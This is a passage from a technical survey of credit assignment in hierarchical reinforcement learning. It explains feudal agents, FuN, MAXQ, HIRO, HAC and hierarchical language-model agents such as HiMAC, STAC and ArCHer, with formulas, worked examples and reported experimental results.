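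The manager still has to work out which of its three sub-goals was at fault, because it receives a single reward of zero for all three. To reward the workers, someone also has to supply a test for each sub-task, such as whether the cup is clean, and a worker may learn to pass the test without doing the job.

### The maze experiment

Dayan and Hinton tested the idea in a maze of 32 by 32 squares, where checking a sub-goal was easy. They divided the maze into quarters, kept dividing each region the same way, and assigned a manager to every region at each level. A manager could order a move to the next region north, south, east or west, or a search for the goal within the current region. The top manager could order only a search, and the lowest level could only move between squares.

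Dayan and Hinton compared their feudal agent with ordinary one-step Q-learning. The feudal agent was slower at first, because many of its moves did not carry out the orders from higher levels, and it had to learn which orders were impossible. Later it improved much faster than the Q-learning agent. When the goal was moved, the feudal agent was slow to stop searching the old location, but then explored efficiently because its lower levels had already learned to move around the maze. In tests on mazes of different sizes, the hierarchy began to help after fewer iterations as the task became more complex. Dayan and Hinton had made little effort to tune either agent, so the size of the advantage is uncertain.

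Dayan and Hinton attributed the later speed to exploration, because a high-level manager can send the agent directly to a distant region. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the manager assigned credit for the final reward any better. Reward hiding helped indirectly by letting the lower levels learn routes that did not lead to the current goal.

Learning those routes can also waste effort, because every worker has to learn to achieve all the sub-goals its manager might set, including useless ones. Dayan and Hinton therefore expected the method to suit environments where the tasks change. Klissarov and colleagues similarly note that reusing a hierarchy's parts across many tasks can make up for the effort of discovering it.

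The division into regions also led to some poor routes, including one place beside the barrier where the agent went north even though going south was better. More seriously, the region alone may not be enough to predict what will happen next, which can make the manager's problem impossible to solve.

### Learning the sub-goals as directions

Unlike the maze, a video game usually has no obvious regions to use as sub-goals. *FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning* (Vezhnevets, Osindero et al., 2017) introduced FuN, an agent whose manager learns its own sub-goals from the screen.

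The manager converts each screen into a vector $s_t$, a list of numbers that summarizes the state. It then outputs a goal $g_t$, which is a direction in the space of these vectors. A goal specifies a kind of change, such as swimming up for air, and the same direction can be useful in many states. Vezhnevets and colleagues also expected that a worker could shift the state in a chosen direction more reliably than it could reach an arbitrary point.

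At every step, the worker picks an action by combining the recent goals with its own view of the screen. The part of the network that feeds in the goals has no constant term, so the worker can't learn to ignore them.

The manager learns from the difference between the state at step $t$ and the state $c$ steps later, where $c$ was 10 in the experiments:

$$\nabla g_t = A_t^M\, \nabla_\theta \cos\bigl(s_{t+c}-s_t,\; g_t(\theta)\bigr), \qquad A_t^M = G_t - V_t^M$$

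Here $\theta$ stands for the manager's parameters and $V_t^M$ for its critic's estimate of the return. The cosine is 1 if the state moved in the direction of the goal, 0 if it moved at right angles to it and −1 if it moved the opposite way. The update turns the goal toward the direction in which the state moved if the return was better than expected, and away from that direction if it was worse.

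Suppose the correct cabinet is straight ahead in the manager's space and the wrong one is 90 degrees to the left. The manager sets the goal straight ahead, the worker goes left, and the advantage is −0.5. With a step size of 0.1, the update turns the goal about 3 degrees to the right. The goal's cosine with the direction of the correct cabinet stays above 0.99, so the manager's correct choice barely changes. If the manager had set the goal to the left and the worker had gone straight ahead and succeeded, a positive advantage would have turned the goal toward the correct cabinet. Dayan and Hinton's rule would have discarded both attempts.

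The manager's update is weaker when the worker follows the goal closely. If the state moves exactly in the goal's direction, the cosine is at its maximum and its gradient is zero, whatever the advantage. The manager can learn that a goal is bad only if some attempts deviate from the goal's direction and do better or worse than others. The worker's imprecision provides some of this variation, and Vezhnevets and colleagues added more by giving the manager a small chance of issuing a random goal at each step.

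"FeUdal Networks for Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning" justifies the manager's update as a policy gradient for choosing where the agent will be $c$ steps later, so the individual actions in between don't matter. The derivation assumes that the agent's actual directions of movement scatter around the goal in a particular bell-shaped distribution. This approximation improves as the worker learns to follow its goals, but early in training the same goal can lead to very different places.

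### Why the worker also sees the environment reward

The worker's own reward measures how well it has followed its recent goals:

$$r_t^I = \frac{1}{c}\sum_{i=1}^{c}\cos\bigl(s_t-s_{t-i},\; g_{t-i}\bigr)$$

Each term compares a goal from $i$ steps ago with the movement since then. For example, with $c=2$ and cosines of 0.9 and 0.5, the reward is 0.7. No gradient passes from the worker to the manager. Vezhnevets and colleagues argue that if one did, the goals would become internal variables of the network with no meaning as directions.

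Strict reward hiding would train the worker on $r_t^I$ alone. FuN instead trains it to maximize

$$G_t + \alpha\, G_t^I$$

where $G_t^I$ is the return from the worker's own reward and $\alpha$ sets its weight. Vezhnevets and colleagues call this a softer approach than the original, and they justify it by its results.

Suppose that in the cup task, reaching a sub-goal and completing the task each give a reward of 1, and $\alpha$ is 0.5. If the manager's sub-goal is to open the wrong cabinet, a worker that follows it gets 0.5 in total under the mixture, while a worker that opens the right cabinet gets 1. Under strict reward hiding, the first worker would get 1 and the second would get 0. The mixture therefore lets the worker correct a bad sub-goal, and the manager's update then moves the goal toward the action that worked.

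However, this also brings back some of the original noise. A worker that washes the cup properly receives 1.5 if the placing worker later succeeds and 0.5 if it fails, even though the washing was equally good. A larger $\alpha$ makes this variation proportionally smaller, but it also makes the worker follow bad sub-goals more closely.

### What FuN achieved

Vezhnevets and colleagues compared FuN with a flat LSTM agent of about the same size, training both with A3C. In Montezuma's Revenge, where rewards are rare and traps are common, FuN solved the first room in under 200 million training steps and later scored up to 2,600 points. The flat agent needed more than 300 million steps to solve that room, which is worth 400 points, and made no further progress until about 900 million steps.

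Results on the other games were mixed:

- FuN was far ahead in Ms. Pacman, Amidar and Gravitar, games that reward long-term planning.
- In Frostbite, its best version scored about seven times as much as the other agents.
- In Enduro, where a driver has to accelerate and steer for a long time before the first reward, the flat agents failed completely.
- The agents performed equally well in Hero and Space Invaders.
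- The flat agent was better in Seaquest, Breakout and Alien.

The best flat agent in Seaquest and Breakout discounted later rewards more heavily, so Vezhnevets and colleagues concluded that distant rewards matter little in those games. The reported curves average the five best of 100 runs with random settings, so they show what each method can reach rather than its typical performance.

FuN also scored more than 20 times as high as the option-critic in Asterix and more than three times as high in Zaxxon, while the two scored similarly in Seaquest. This comparison is less informative about the feudal design because FuN used a stronger underlying learning method.

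Vezhnevets and colleagues also changed one part of FuN at a time, and these ablations are better evidence about credit assignment. One version kept the same network but dropped the worker's own reward and trained the manager with gradients from the worker, much as in the option-critic. It performed significantly worse, so the separate learning signals contributed to the gain. Versions that gave the worker fixed target points instead of directions, or trained the manager with an ordinary policy gradient, also performed worse.

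A worker trained only on its own reward did better than these three versions but worse than the full agent. The best weight $\alpha$ depended on the game. In Gravitar and Amidar, scores rose with $\alpha$ up to 1, the highest value tested, while in other games a lower value could be best.

Reducing the manager's time scale $c$ from 10 to 1 hurt performance, but less than the other changes did. The manager still helped when its goals covered only one step, so a shorter chain of upper-level decisions cannot explain the whole gain. The manager's memory mattered more. FuN's manager uses a network that updates a different tenth of its memory at each step, which helps it retain information for longer. The agent failed badly when a standard LSTM replaced this network. The network didn't help a flat agent and generally made it worse.

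Separating the levels also made the agent easier to adapt. Vezhnevets and colleagues trained agents that repeated each action four times, then continued training them with a new action at every step. In every game in this test, the transferred FuN agents did better than agents trained from scratch. The flat agent benefited from its earlier training only in Ms. Pacman.

### MAXQ and the value of what comes next

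FuN's mixture gives a worker some of the final reward without identifying which part of the return came from its own sub-task. Dietterich (2000), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition*, separates the two explicitly. A programmer first divides the task into sub-tasks and defines when each one ends and which actions or smaller sub-tasks it may use. The value of choosing $a$ within sub-task $i$ is then

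$$Q(i,s,a) = V(a,s) + C(i,s,a)$$

$V(a,s)$ is the expected reward while $a$ runs. The completion term $C(i,s,a)$ is the expected reward from the end of $a$ to the end of $i$:

$$C(i,s,a) = \sum_{s',N} P_i(s',N \mid s,a)\,\gamma^N\, Q\bigl(i,s',\pi_i(s')\bigr)$$

The sum covers every state $s'$ in which $a$ might end and every number of steps $N$ it might take. If $a$ is itself a sub-task, its value splits in the same way, and so on down to single actions.

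Dietterich's main example is a taxi on a grid of 25 squares. Each action costs 1, and delivering the passenger earns 20. Suppose the passenger is one square north of the taxi, and the destination is seven moves from there. The move north is worth −1 and completes the drive to the passenger, so the completion term for the drive is 0. Picking up the passenger then costs 1. The seven moves and the drop-off cost 8 and earn 20, giving a completion term of 12 for the whole task. The value of the starting state is therefore

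$$-1 + 0 - 1 + 12 = 10$$

In the cup task, suppose that finding and cleaning the cup always work, placing it works 80% of the time, and $\gamma = 1$. Finding and cleaning the cup each have a value of 0 and a completion term of 0.8, while placing it has a value of 0.8 and a completion term of 0. The sum is 0.8 for each sub-task, so the upper level can learn that all three are worth choosing. But the finding and cleaning sub-policies can't learn from the final reward, because it arrives after they have ended.

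Sub-policies can learn from a pseudo-reward, an artificial reward that depends on the state in which a sub-task ends. Dietterich usually set it to 0 for a successful ending and to a fixed penalty, such as −100, for any other. A sub-policy for cleaning a cup would then get 0 for washing it and −100 for dropping it.

If pseudo-rewards entered the upper level's calculations, they would change the task the agent is solving. MAXQ therefore learns two completion terms for each choice. One includes the pseudo-reward, and the sub-policy uses it to choose actions. The other includes only real rewards and contributes to the value the parent task uses. Unlike a strict feudal worker, a MAXQ sub-policy also learns from any real rewards, positive or negative, that it receives while running.

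### Rewards that arrive in the wrong sub-task

A reward can arrive during one sub-task because of a decision made in another. Dietterich's taxi has a fuel tank and incurs a penalty of 20 if it runs empty. The upper level decides when to refuel, but the penalty always arrives during a drive. A driving sub-policy that observes only the taxi's location and target cannot predict the penalty, because it depends on how much fuel is left.

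Dietterich calls this the hierarchical credit assignment problem. He has the programmer split the reward by hand, so that the driving sub-task is penalized for each move and the top level for running out of fuel. He found this easy in the tasks he studied but left an automatic method for future research.

Dietterich could have let the driving sub-policy observe the fuel level, but ignoring such details is the main source of MAXQ's efficiency. In the original taxi task, flat Q-learning stores 3,000 values. MAXQ stores 14,000 if every sub-task observes the full state, but only 632 if each one ignores whatever doesn't affect it. For example, the route to the passenger doesn't depend on where the passenger wants to go.

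Ignoring irrelevant details also sped up learning in a harder version of the taxi task, where the taxi sometimes slipped sideways and passengers sometimes changed their destination. MAXQ with the full state learned more slowly than the flat agent. With those details removed from its sub-tasks, it reached the best performance its hierarchy allowed after about 40,000 steps, and the flat agent needed about twice as many. The flat agent eventually overtook it, because the hierarchy was slow to react when a passenger changed destination.

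In a large maze, however, MAXQ learned about ten times as fast as the flat agent, even though there were essentially no details for it to ignore. The programmer had built a good deal of knowledge about the maze's hallways and obstacles into the sub-tasks, so the division of credit was not the only difference between the two agents.

Dietterich also applied MAXQ to Dayan and Hinton's task, where it performed better than the feudal method. A feudal manager uses only values learned at its own level, whereas a MAXQ parent adds its completion term to the values learned for its sub-tasks.

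### The nearest door

A sub-policy can solve its own sub-task perfectly and still worsen performance on the whole task. Suppose a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal outside, and it receives a reward of -1 for every step.

| Door | Steps to the door | Steps from the door to the goal | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Left | 3 | 10 | 13 |
| Right | 5 | 4 | 9 |

A sub-policy rewarded for leaving quickly takes the left door, because −3 is better than −5. The robot then needs 13 steps instead of 9. The cup task would have the same problem if the kitchen had two sinks and the nearer one was far from the cabinet.

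Dietterich distinguishes two standards for judging such a policy. A policy is recursively optimal if every sub-policy is the best one for its own sub-task, given the sub-policies below it. It is hierarchically optimal if no other policy that fits the hierarchy earns a higher total reward. Taking the left door is recursively optimal, and taking the right door is hierarchically optimal. MAXQ guarantees only recursive optimality, and Dietterich warns that the result can be much worse than the best policy the hierarchy allows.

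The completion term doesn't correct the mistake by itself. The upper level correctly values leaving the room at −3 − 10 = −13, but it has no other way to leave. If the programmer defines a separate sub-task for each door, the upper level can compare −13 for the left door with −5 − 4 = −9 for the right and choose correctly. Each sub-policy remains reusable, because the way to a door doesn't depend on the goal. However, this requires an additional sub-task for every exit, which becomes impractical when a sub-task can end in thousands of states.

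A pseudo-reward can make the correction within a single sub-task. If leaving by the left door carries a pseudo-reward of −10 and leaving by the right door −4, the sub-policy's return for each door equals the true total, so it takes the right door. A rough estimate of these pseudo-rewards may not be enough. A penalty of 3 on the left door alone would fix the choice from the original starting point, where the left door would return −6 and the right door −5. But for a robot that starts one step closer to the left door and one step farther from the right, the left door would return −5 and the right door −6. It would go left and take 12 steps in total instead of 10.

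The correct pseudo-rewards are the values of the states outside the doors, but the agent is usually still learning those values. Dietterich describes a method by Dean and Lin that starts by guessing them, solves the whole task, replaces the guesses with the resulting values, and repeats. This method eventually finds a hierarchically optimal policy, but solving the task repeatedly may take longer than solving it once without a hierarchy.

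Accurate pseudo-rewards also make the sub-policy specific to one goal. Suppose the goal moves and is now 4 steps from the left door and 10 from the right.

| Sub-policy for leaving the room | Steps to the original goal | Steps to the new goal |
|---|---|---|
| Takes the nearest door | 13 | 7 |
| Uses pseudo-rewards for the original goal | 9 | 15 |
| Adapts its choice to the goal | 9 | 7 |

The sub-policy that ignores the goal takes 4 more steps than the best route to the original goal, but it is optimal for the new one. The sub-policy tuned to the original goal takes 8 extra steps after the goal moves. To do well in both cases, the sub-policy has to depend on the goal's location, which means observing more of the state and learning more values. MAXQ lets a programmer add this complexity only where it is worthwhile. *A Tutorial on Bayesian Optimization of Expensive Cost Functions* (2010) explains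 that a sub-task can take its wider context into account if the relevant features are added to its parameters. The room's sub-task would become "leave the room on the way to this goal", with values for each possible goal.

### Passing the value of each exit down

Marthi, Russell and Andre (2012), in *A Compact, Hierarchically Optimal Q-function Decomposition*, looked for a way to keep sub-tasks simple without ignoring what happens after they end. They start from a split with three terms:

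$$Q = Q_r + Q_c + Q_e$$

$Q_r$ is the expected reward during the chosen action, $Q_c$ is the expected reward from then until the current sub-task ends, and $Q_e$ is the expected reward after the sub-task ends. MAXQ has only the first two terms. For a robot heading to the left door, the three terms are −1, −2 and −10. For a robot heading to the right door, they are −1, −4 and −4. With all three terms, the totals are −13 for the left door and −9 for the right, so the sub-policy takes the right door.

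However, $Q_e$ can depend on almost anything that affects later rewards, so the number of values to learn can grow exponentially with the number of variables in the state. Marthi and colleagues replace it with two parts that are easier to learn:

$$Q_e(s,a) = \sum_{s'} P_e(s' \mid s,a)\, V(s')$$

The sub-task learns $P_e$, the probability of ending in each exit state $s'$. Its parent supplies $V(s')$, the value of continuing from there. In the room, the parent would pass down −10 for the left door and −4 for the right, and would swap them when the goal moved. The exit probabilities still depend on how the agent behaves inside the room, so the agent has to relearn them if the new values change its route.

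A sub-task with only one possible exit state doesn't need $Q_e$, because every action leads to the same later value, and adding the same number to every action's value doesn't change which action is best. Driving a taxi to a fixed location is such a sub-task if the state doesn't include fuel. When fuel is included, a longer route leaves less of it at the end, so the exit state depends on the route.

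Marthi and colleagues tested their method with a taxi that chose between two passengers on a 6-by-6 grid. A recursively optimal learner ended up with a slightly worse policy because it drove generous passengers to remote places too often, counting the fare but not the disadvantage of finishing far from the next passenger. The method with exit probabilities avoided this and learned slightly faster than one that learned $Q_e$ directly.

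Marthi and colleagues then added traffic that affected future tolls but didn't depend on which passenger the taxi chose. The method had trouble learning to choose passengers reliably. Once it could use the fact that the choice didn't affect traffic, it learned as quickly as before. But a designer has to know and specify such facts, and some tasks don't allow an exact simplification. If traffic changes at every step and the taxi can choose between a slow, safe road and a fast, dangerous one, current traffic affects which road it will take later and therefore where and when the drive will end. They saw no way to represent the exit probabilities both exactly and compactly here, and suggested approximating them.

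## How can the upper and lower levels learn at the same time?

The examples so far mostly treat the worker's skill as fixed, but in practice the manager and the worker often learn together. As the worker learns, the same sub-goal leads to different results, so the manager's past experience is an inaccurate guide to the value of its current choices.

Suppose that the worker puts the cup in the right cabinet in 10% of its attempts in the first week of training and in 90% by the fourth. If the manager learns from 300 stored attempts from the first week and 100 from the fourth, it will value the sub-goal "place the cup" at 0.3, although its current value is 0.9. If the manager could also have the cup handed to someone who puts it away half the time, it would choose that instead, and the worker would get less practice at placing cups. Klissarov and colleagues describe a similar cycle in agents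 that learn where each option may start. An option that fails in some state becomes less likely to start there, which deprives its sub-policy of the experience it needs to improve.

Srivastava and Jerath (2026), in *S3*, express the dependence as a formula. If the manager sets sub-goal $g_t$ in state $s_t$, the probability of being in state $s_{t+c}$ after $c$ steps is

$$P(s_{t+c}\mid s_t,g_t)=\sum\prod_{k=0}^{c-1}\pi_{lo}(a_{t+k}\mid s_{t+k},g_t)\;p(s_{t+k+1}\mid s_{t+k},a_{t+k})$$

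The sum covers every path the worker might take. The environment's probabilities $p$ stay the same, but the worker's policy $\pi_{lo}$ changes with every update, so the manager in effect faces a new environment each time, a problem called non-stationarity. It also affects the worker, which has to learn from a changing mix of sub-goals.

This does more harm the longer the agent keeps its experience. On-policy methods, such as A3C and PPO, learn from recent experience and then discard it. Off-policy methods store experience in a replay buffer and reuse it many times. They usually need far less interaction with the environment, but the buffer mixes results from many versions of the worker.

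### Relabelling old goals

Nachum, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Data-Efficient Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, designed an agent called HIRO that trains both levels off-policy. Every $c$ steps, its manager sets a goal $g_t$, which is a desired change in the state. FuN's goals are directions in a learned space, whereas HIRO's are changes in observed quantities, such as the position of a robot's body and limbs. The worker's reward is the negative distance to the target:

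$$r_t=-\lVert s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}\rVert_2$$

Between the manager's decisions, a fixed rule carries the goal forward so that the target stays in the same place:

$$g_{t+1}=s_t+g_t-s_{t+1}$$

For example, suppose the manager sets a goal for a robot carrying the cup to move 5 meters toward the cabinet. If the robot moves 1 meter toward it, its reward is −4 and its new goal is to move the remaining 4 meters.

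For the manager, the agent stores the starting state, the goal, the total reward over the $c$ steps and the final state. It also keeps the worker's actions. Before the manager learns from this record, HIRO replaces the goal with the one that would make the current worker most likely to take those same actions:

$$\tilde g_t=\arg\max_{g_t}\left[-\frac12\sum_{i=t}^{t+c-1}\lVert a_i-\mu^{lo}(s_i,g_i)\rVert_2^2\right]$$

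Here $\mu^{lo}(s_i,g_i)$ is the action the current worker would take in the stored state $s_i$, where $g_i$ is the candidate goal carried forward to step $i$. HIRO compares only 10 candidates: the original goal, the change in state that occurred, and eight random goals centered on that change.

Suppose the robot was told to move 5 meters but moved only 1 meter in each of two steps. The current worker covers half the remaining distance at every step.

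| Candidate goal | Current worker's moves in the stored states | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 5 m (original) | 2.5 m, 2 m | −1.625 |
| 2 m (actual change) | 1 m, 0.5 m | −0.125 |
| 2.5 m (random candidate) | 1.25 m, 0.75 m | −0.0625 |

HIRO relabels the goal as 2.5 meters and leaves the states and rewards unchanged. The manager no longer learns that setting a goal of 5 meters gets the robot only 2 meters closer. The correction is approximate because there may be no goal that would make the current worker behave exactly as the old one did. Nachum and colleagues also tried weighting each record by how likely its actions had become under the current worker. This weighting is unbiased but was too noisy to work well.

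The HIRO experiments used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. In Gather, the ant scores a point for each apple it collects and loses one for each bomb. In Maze, it has to follow a U-shaped corridor. In Push, it has to move a block out of its way, and in Fall, it has to push a block into a chasm and cross on top of it. The table shows the best policy's results within 10 million steps, averaged over 10 runs.

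| Agent | Gather (score) | Maze | Push | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HIRO | 3.02 | 99% | 92% | 66% |
| FuN's main ideas in HIRO's code | 0.01 | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| SNN4HRL (skills trained first, then frozen) | 1.92 | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| VIME (flat, rewards exploration) | 1.42 | 0% | 2% | 0% |

The FuN comparison is less informative than it looks, because Nachum and colleagues had no official FuN code and left out the manager's special memory network, which had been important in FuN's own tests. The three navigation tasks gave a reward at every step for being close to the target, so they don't test how well HIRO learns from a single reward at the end.

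HIRO did quite well even without relabelling. Relabelling made a clear difference mainly in the harder tasks, Push and Fall. Stale experience therefore isn't always a serious problem, at least when the task reward is frequent.

### Treating the worker as already perfect

HIRO relabels goals to match what the current worker can do. *Learning Multi-Level Hierarchies with Hindsight* (Levy, Platt and colleagues, 2017) instead trains each level as if the level below it were already perfect. Its method, Hierarchical Actor-Critic (HAC), can have more than two levels. Each level sets a state as the sub-goal for the level below, which gets at most $H$ attempts to reach it.

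HAC's main tool is the hindsight action transition, which replaces the sub-goal in the manager's record with the state the worker actually reached. Suppose the manager asks the worker to put the cup in the cabinet, and the worker leaves it on the counter. HAC records the sub-goal as putting the cup on the counter. The manager's reward is −1 because the task isn't finished, and it would be 0 if it were. Poor execution therefore doesn't lower the value of "Place the cup". For the robot that moved 2 meters, HAC would record a goal of 2 meters, since a perfect worker goes exactly where the manager sends it.

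HAC also creates hindsight goal transitions at every level. These are copies of the records with the original goal replaced by a state the agent reached. In one copy, the worker's goal becomes the cup on the counter, so its last action earns 0 instead of −1. Every sequence of actions now includes a success, so the agent can learn even from a failed attempt how to get to the states it reached.

With these two techniques alone, the manager learns only from records of sub-goals that the worker reached within $H$ attempts, so its critic can give high values to impossible ones. HAC addresses this with sub-goal testing. In 30% of cases, the worker follows its current policy without the random variation it normally uses to explore. If it misses the sub-goal, the manager receives a penalty of $-H$.

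If a sub-goal is too far away for any worker, the penalty is the only evidence, so the sub-goal's value falls to $-H$. A sub-goal that the current worker reaches reliably is almost unaffected. If a perfect worker could reach the sub-goal but the current one can't, the value is a weighted average of hindsight records and penalties. With $H=10$, four hindsight records of −2 and one penalty of −10 give −3.6. The penalty becomes outdated as the worker improves, so the original problem returns in a milder form. Levy and colleagues expect hindsight records to dominate because every sub-goal produces one, but only some sub-goals are tested.

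Levy and colleagues compared flat, two-level and three-level agents on grid worlds, a pendulum, a robot arm and two ant tasks. The two-level agents had higher success rates than the flat ones in every task, and the three-level agents did better still. The flat agents also learned from hindsight goals, so that technique alone doesn't explain the difference. They reported the first agents to learn three levels together in tasks with continuous states and actions.

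Removing sub-goal testing led managers to set unrealistic sub-goals. Penalizing managers for every missed sub-goal, including misses caused by the worker's random exploration, also hurt performance, probably because it made managers too cautious.

Two-level HAC also clearly outperformed HIRO on the pendulum, the robot arm and one ant task, but HIRO doesn't use hindsight goals, so the difference may not come from how the two methods relabel the manager's choices. *Guided Cooperation in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning via Model-based Rollout* (2023) compares HIRO's and HAC's relabelling within one agent on the U-shaped ant maze. Both sped up learning, and HIRO's worked better. Given the mixed results, neither is clearly better overall.

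HAC's assumption also fails if the environment changes while the worker is acting. Suppose a pot is heating on the stove while the agent looks for the cup. A slow worker and a fast one both find the cup, but the pot may boil over before the slow one does. Recording "find the cup" as a success hides this difference. *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Timed Subgoals* (2021) has the manager also set the time at which the worker should reach each sub-goal. Combined with hindsight actions, this makes the manager's problem fully stationary, provided the agent doesn't influence the rest of the environment.

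Srivastava and Jerath argue that relabelling treats only the symptoms of non-stationarity. Their manager learns to predict where the current worker will end up and receives an extra reward for choosing predictable sub-goals. For example, it would choose a nearby hallway junction over a narrow doorway that the worker only sometimes gets through. Their method builds on HRAC, which restricts the manager to nearby sub-goals, and they report better results than HIRO and HRAC on long tasks with a simulated ant. However, the extra reward may leave the worker with little practice at getting through doorways.

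### Slowing or freezing one level

Another solution is to keep one level still while the other learns. *Safe and Generalizable Hierarchical Multi-Agent RL via Constraint Manifold Control* (2026) proves that if the lower level has nothing to learn, the probabilities of each upper-level choice's results stay the same throughout training. Nachum and colleagues tried this by training HIRO's worker on random goals for 2 million steps, freezing it and then training the manager. This beat the full method in Gather, so relabelling hadn't removed all the harm caused by a changing worker. But it did worse in the harder navigation tasks, where the worker needed new skills as the manager reached new places.

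A gentler approach is to make the manager learn more slowly than the worker. Klissarov and colleagues say that non-stationarity in hierarchies is still poorly understood, but this approach now has a mathematical guarantee. Manenti and Iannelli (2025), in *Convergence and stability of Q-learning in Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning*, studied a manager with learning rate $\beta(n)$ and a worker with learning rate $\alpha(n)$ after $n$ updates. They require

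$$\lim_{n\to\infty}\frac{\beta(n)}{\alpha(n)}=0$$

The manager then changes so slowly that the worker can adapt fully to each version of it. Manenti and Iannelli proved that both levels converge to values that are optimal given the other level's policy. The proof assumes a finite number of states, endless exploration and on-policy data, so it doesn't cover HIRO's replay buffer or neural networks.

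In their grid experiment, the agent eventually earned as much reward as flat Q-learning. A faster manager sped up learning at first, but one that was too fast could prevent the agent from finding the best policy. The theorem doesn't give the best speed for a particular task.

*HILONet* (2020) combines relabelling with delayed updates and a smaller replay buffer for the manager. A smaller buffer discards outdated records sooner but leaves the manager less experience to learn from.

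### When sub-goals are sentences

HIRO needs to subtract states from one another, measure distances between them and pick random goals near a given one. Even when states are lists of numbers, performance depends on the choice of goal space. When Nachum and colleagues used a learned goal space instead of observed positions, the agent scored 0.03 in Gather and failed every navigation task. HAC needs to treat any state as a possible sub-goal and test whether the worker reached it, using thresholds that Levy and colleagues set by hand.

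When sub-goals are sentences, such as "place the cup" and "clean the cup", there is no obvious way to measure the distance between them. A language model can still calculate how likely its old actions would be under a different sub-goal, so HIRO's score remains usable, but there is no simple way to generate nearby sentences as candidates. For hindsight actions, a person or another model would have to describe what the worker achieved, and the manager would learn from any mistake in the description. A program could check whether the cup is clean, but Klissarov and colleagues point out that rewards written as code need a symbolic description of the environment, which may not be available outside simulations.

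Language-model agents are therefore often trained one level at a time, which avoids relabelling. *HTAA* (2026) keeps lower-level agents frozen to prevent non-stationarity, and Kimi K2.5's sub-agents are also frozen. *SCOPE* (2025) first trains the lower level, then trains the manager in a simulation that includes the lower level. The simulation checks whether the lower level can achieve each sub-goal within a set number of steps, much like HAC's sub-goal testing.

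Other methods train one level at a time, alternating between them. In *HiMAC* (Jin, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a planner writes a full list of sub-goals and an executor carries them out. In the first phase, the planner writes several plans and learns from how well the current executor does with each. In the second, the executor makes several attempts at the best plan and learns from the results. The executor outputs a special token to mark a sub-goal complete, so the method doesn't need to measure the distance to the sub-goal. However, the executor can output this token too early.

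With a model of 1.5 billion parameters, HiMAC succeeded on 89.9% of tasks in ALFWorld, a text-based household simulation, compared with 86.1% for GiGPO, a flat method related to GRPO. In WebShop, a simulated shopping site, it reached 83.4%, compared with 67.4% for the best competing reinforcement learning method. These comparisons don't separate the benefit of alternating from the benefit of having a plan. Alternating reduces non-stationarity here but doesn't eliminate it, because the planner and executor share parameters and updating one can change the other.

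Training schedules vary. *K^2-Agent* (2026) refines the planner's knowledge three times for each round of executor training. *MATCH* (2026), a navigation system, trains the executor first, then freezes it while the planner imitates a teacher. The teacher doesn't account for which places the executor can reach, so the planner learns this in a final stage that trains both levels together. *PilotRL* (2025) also ends with joint training. In these two systems, training the levels separately first postpones the problem of simultaneous learning until both levels are more capable.

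Peng and colleagues train both levels of HiPER jointly. In *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Stable Temporal Abstraction for Language Model Agents*, Hamidi, Cheng and colleagues (2026) found an instability in HiPER resembling the collapse of options. By the end of training, the agent was replacing a sub-goal after only one turn in 55% of all turns in ALFWorld and 60% in WebShop. It also sometimes kept sub-goals for too long. Unlike the deliberation cost, which penalizes every switch, their method, STAC, penalizes these two mistakes, and only in the update for the decision to keep or replace a sub-goal.

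STAC reduced premature replacement to 7% of turns in ALFWorld and 15% in WebShop. With the small model Qwen3-0.6B, success rose from 83.3% to 91.4% in ALFWorld and from 61.4% to 69.3% in WebShop. Each result is an average of only three runs, and the 95% confidence interval for the ALFWorld gain is 0.2 to 16 points. The ALFWorld gain was larger with Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, whose success rate rose from 28.6% to 52.1%.

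## How is one final reward divided among the turns of a language-model agent?

A language-model agent makes decisions on two levels even if it never states a sub-goal. Its trajectory is a sequence of turns, and each turn is a sequence of tokens, usually some reasoning followed by an action such as "open cabinet 2". A turn works much like an option that ends when the model finishes its response. Training therefore has to divide the final reward twice, first among the turns and then among the tokens of each turn.

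Zhang puts typical trajectories in ALFWorld and WebShop at 5 to 20 turns and 5,000 to 30,000 tokens. In SWE-bench, where agents fix real bugs in software projects, they run from 20 to more than 100 turns and from 100,000 to over 500,000 tokens. GRPO gives the same advantage to every token the agent writes in such a trajectory.

### The echo trap

Such coarse credit may lead to repetitive behavior. *RAGEN* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) trained small Qwen2.5 models on a gambling task, WebShop and two grid games, Sokoban, which involves pushing boxes, and Frozen Lake, which has random slips. Each attempt had at most five turns. In the gambling task and Sokoban, performance improved at first and then collapsed. The model's reasoning about the gambling task was varied early in training but later repeated the same phrases. Wang and colleagues called this the echo trap. The spread of rewards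 often shrank well before the average reward fell. In one Frozen Lake run, the spread dropped at training step 40 and the average at step 90.

Zhang attributes the echo trap to whole-episode credit, which is too noisy to separate productive actions from redundant ones. The experiments support this only in part. PPO, whose critic gives each token its own advantage, lasted longer than GRPO in the gambling task and Sokoban but still collapsed. GRPO was more stable in Frozen Lake, and neither method collapsed in WebShop. The gambling task also takes only one turn, so dividing the reward poorly among turns can't explain the collapse there.

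Wang and colleagues made training more stable without changing how credit was divided within an attempt, by training only on the starting situations where the agent's results varied most. In Frozen Lake, keeping the most varied 75% delayed PPO's collapse from step 100 to step 140, and keeping 50% prevented it.

### ArCHer's critic for turns

*ArCHer* (Zhou, Zanette and colleagues, 2024) trains each level with its own learning method. The upper level is a critic that evaluates each turn, treating the whole response as one action, but doesn't choose anything. It learns off-policy from a store of past turns, moving its estimate $Q(s,a)$ toward $r+\gamma V(s')$. It also moves $V(s)$ toward the average $Q$ of the responses the current model would write in state $s$.

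The lower level is the language model itself, which learns on-policy. It writes new responses to stored situations, and the critic's advantage serves as the reward for each response. For a response $a$ of $L$ tokens, the update to the model's parameters $\theta$ is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{L} A(s,a)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\bigl(a^i \mid s, a^{1:i-1}\bigr), \qquad A(s,a)=Q(s,a)-V(s)$$

where $a^i$ is the $i$-th token. All tokens of a response get the same advantage, but different turns can get different ones. With a critic as good as the one in the first cup example, the tokens that wash the cup would get +0.10 and those that open the wrong cabinet −0.60. Zhou and colleagues also describe an optional baseline that predicts the advantage from the tokens written so far, which lets credit vary within a turn.

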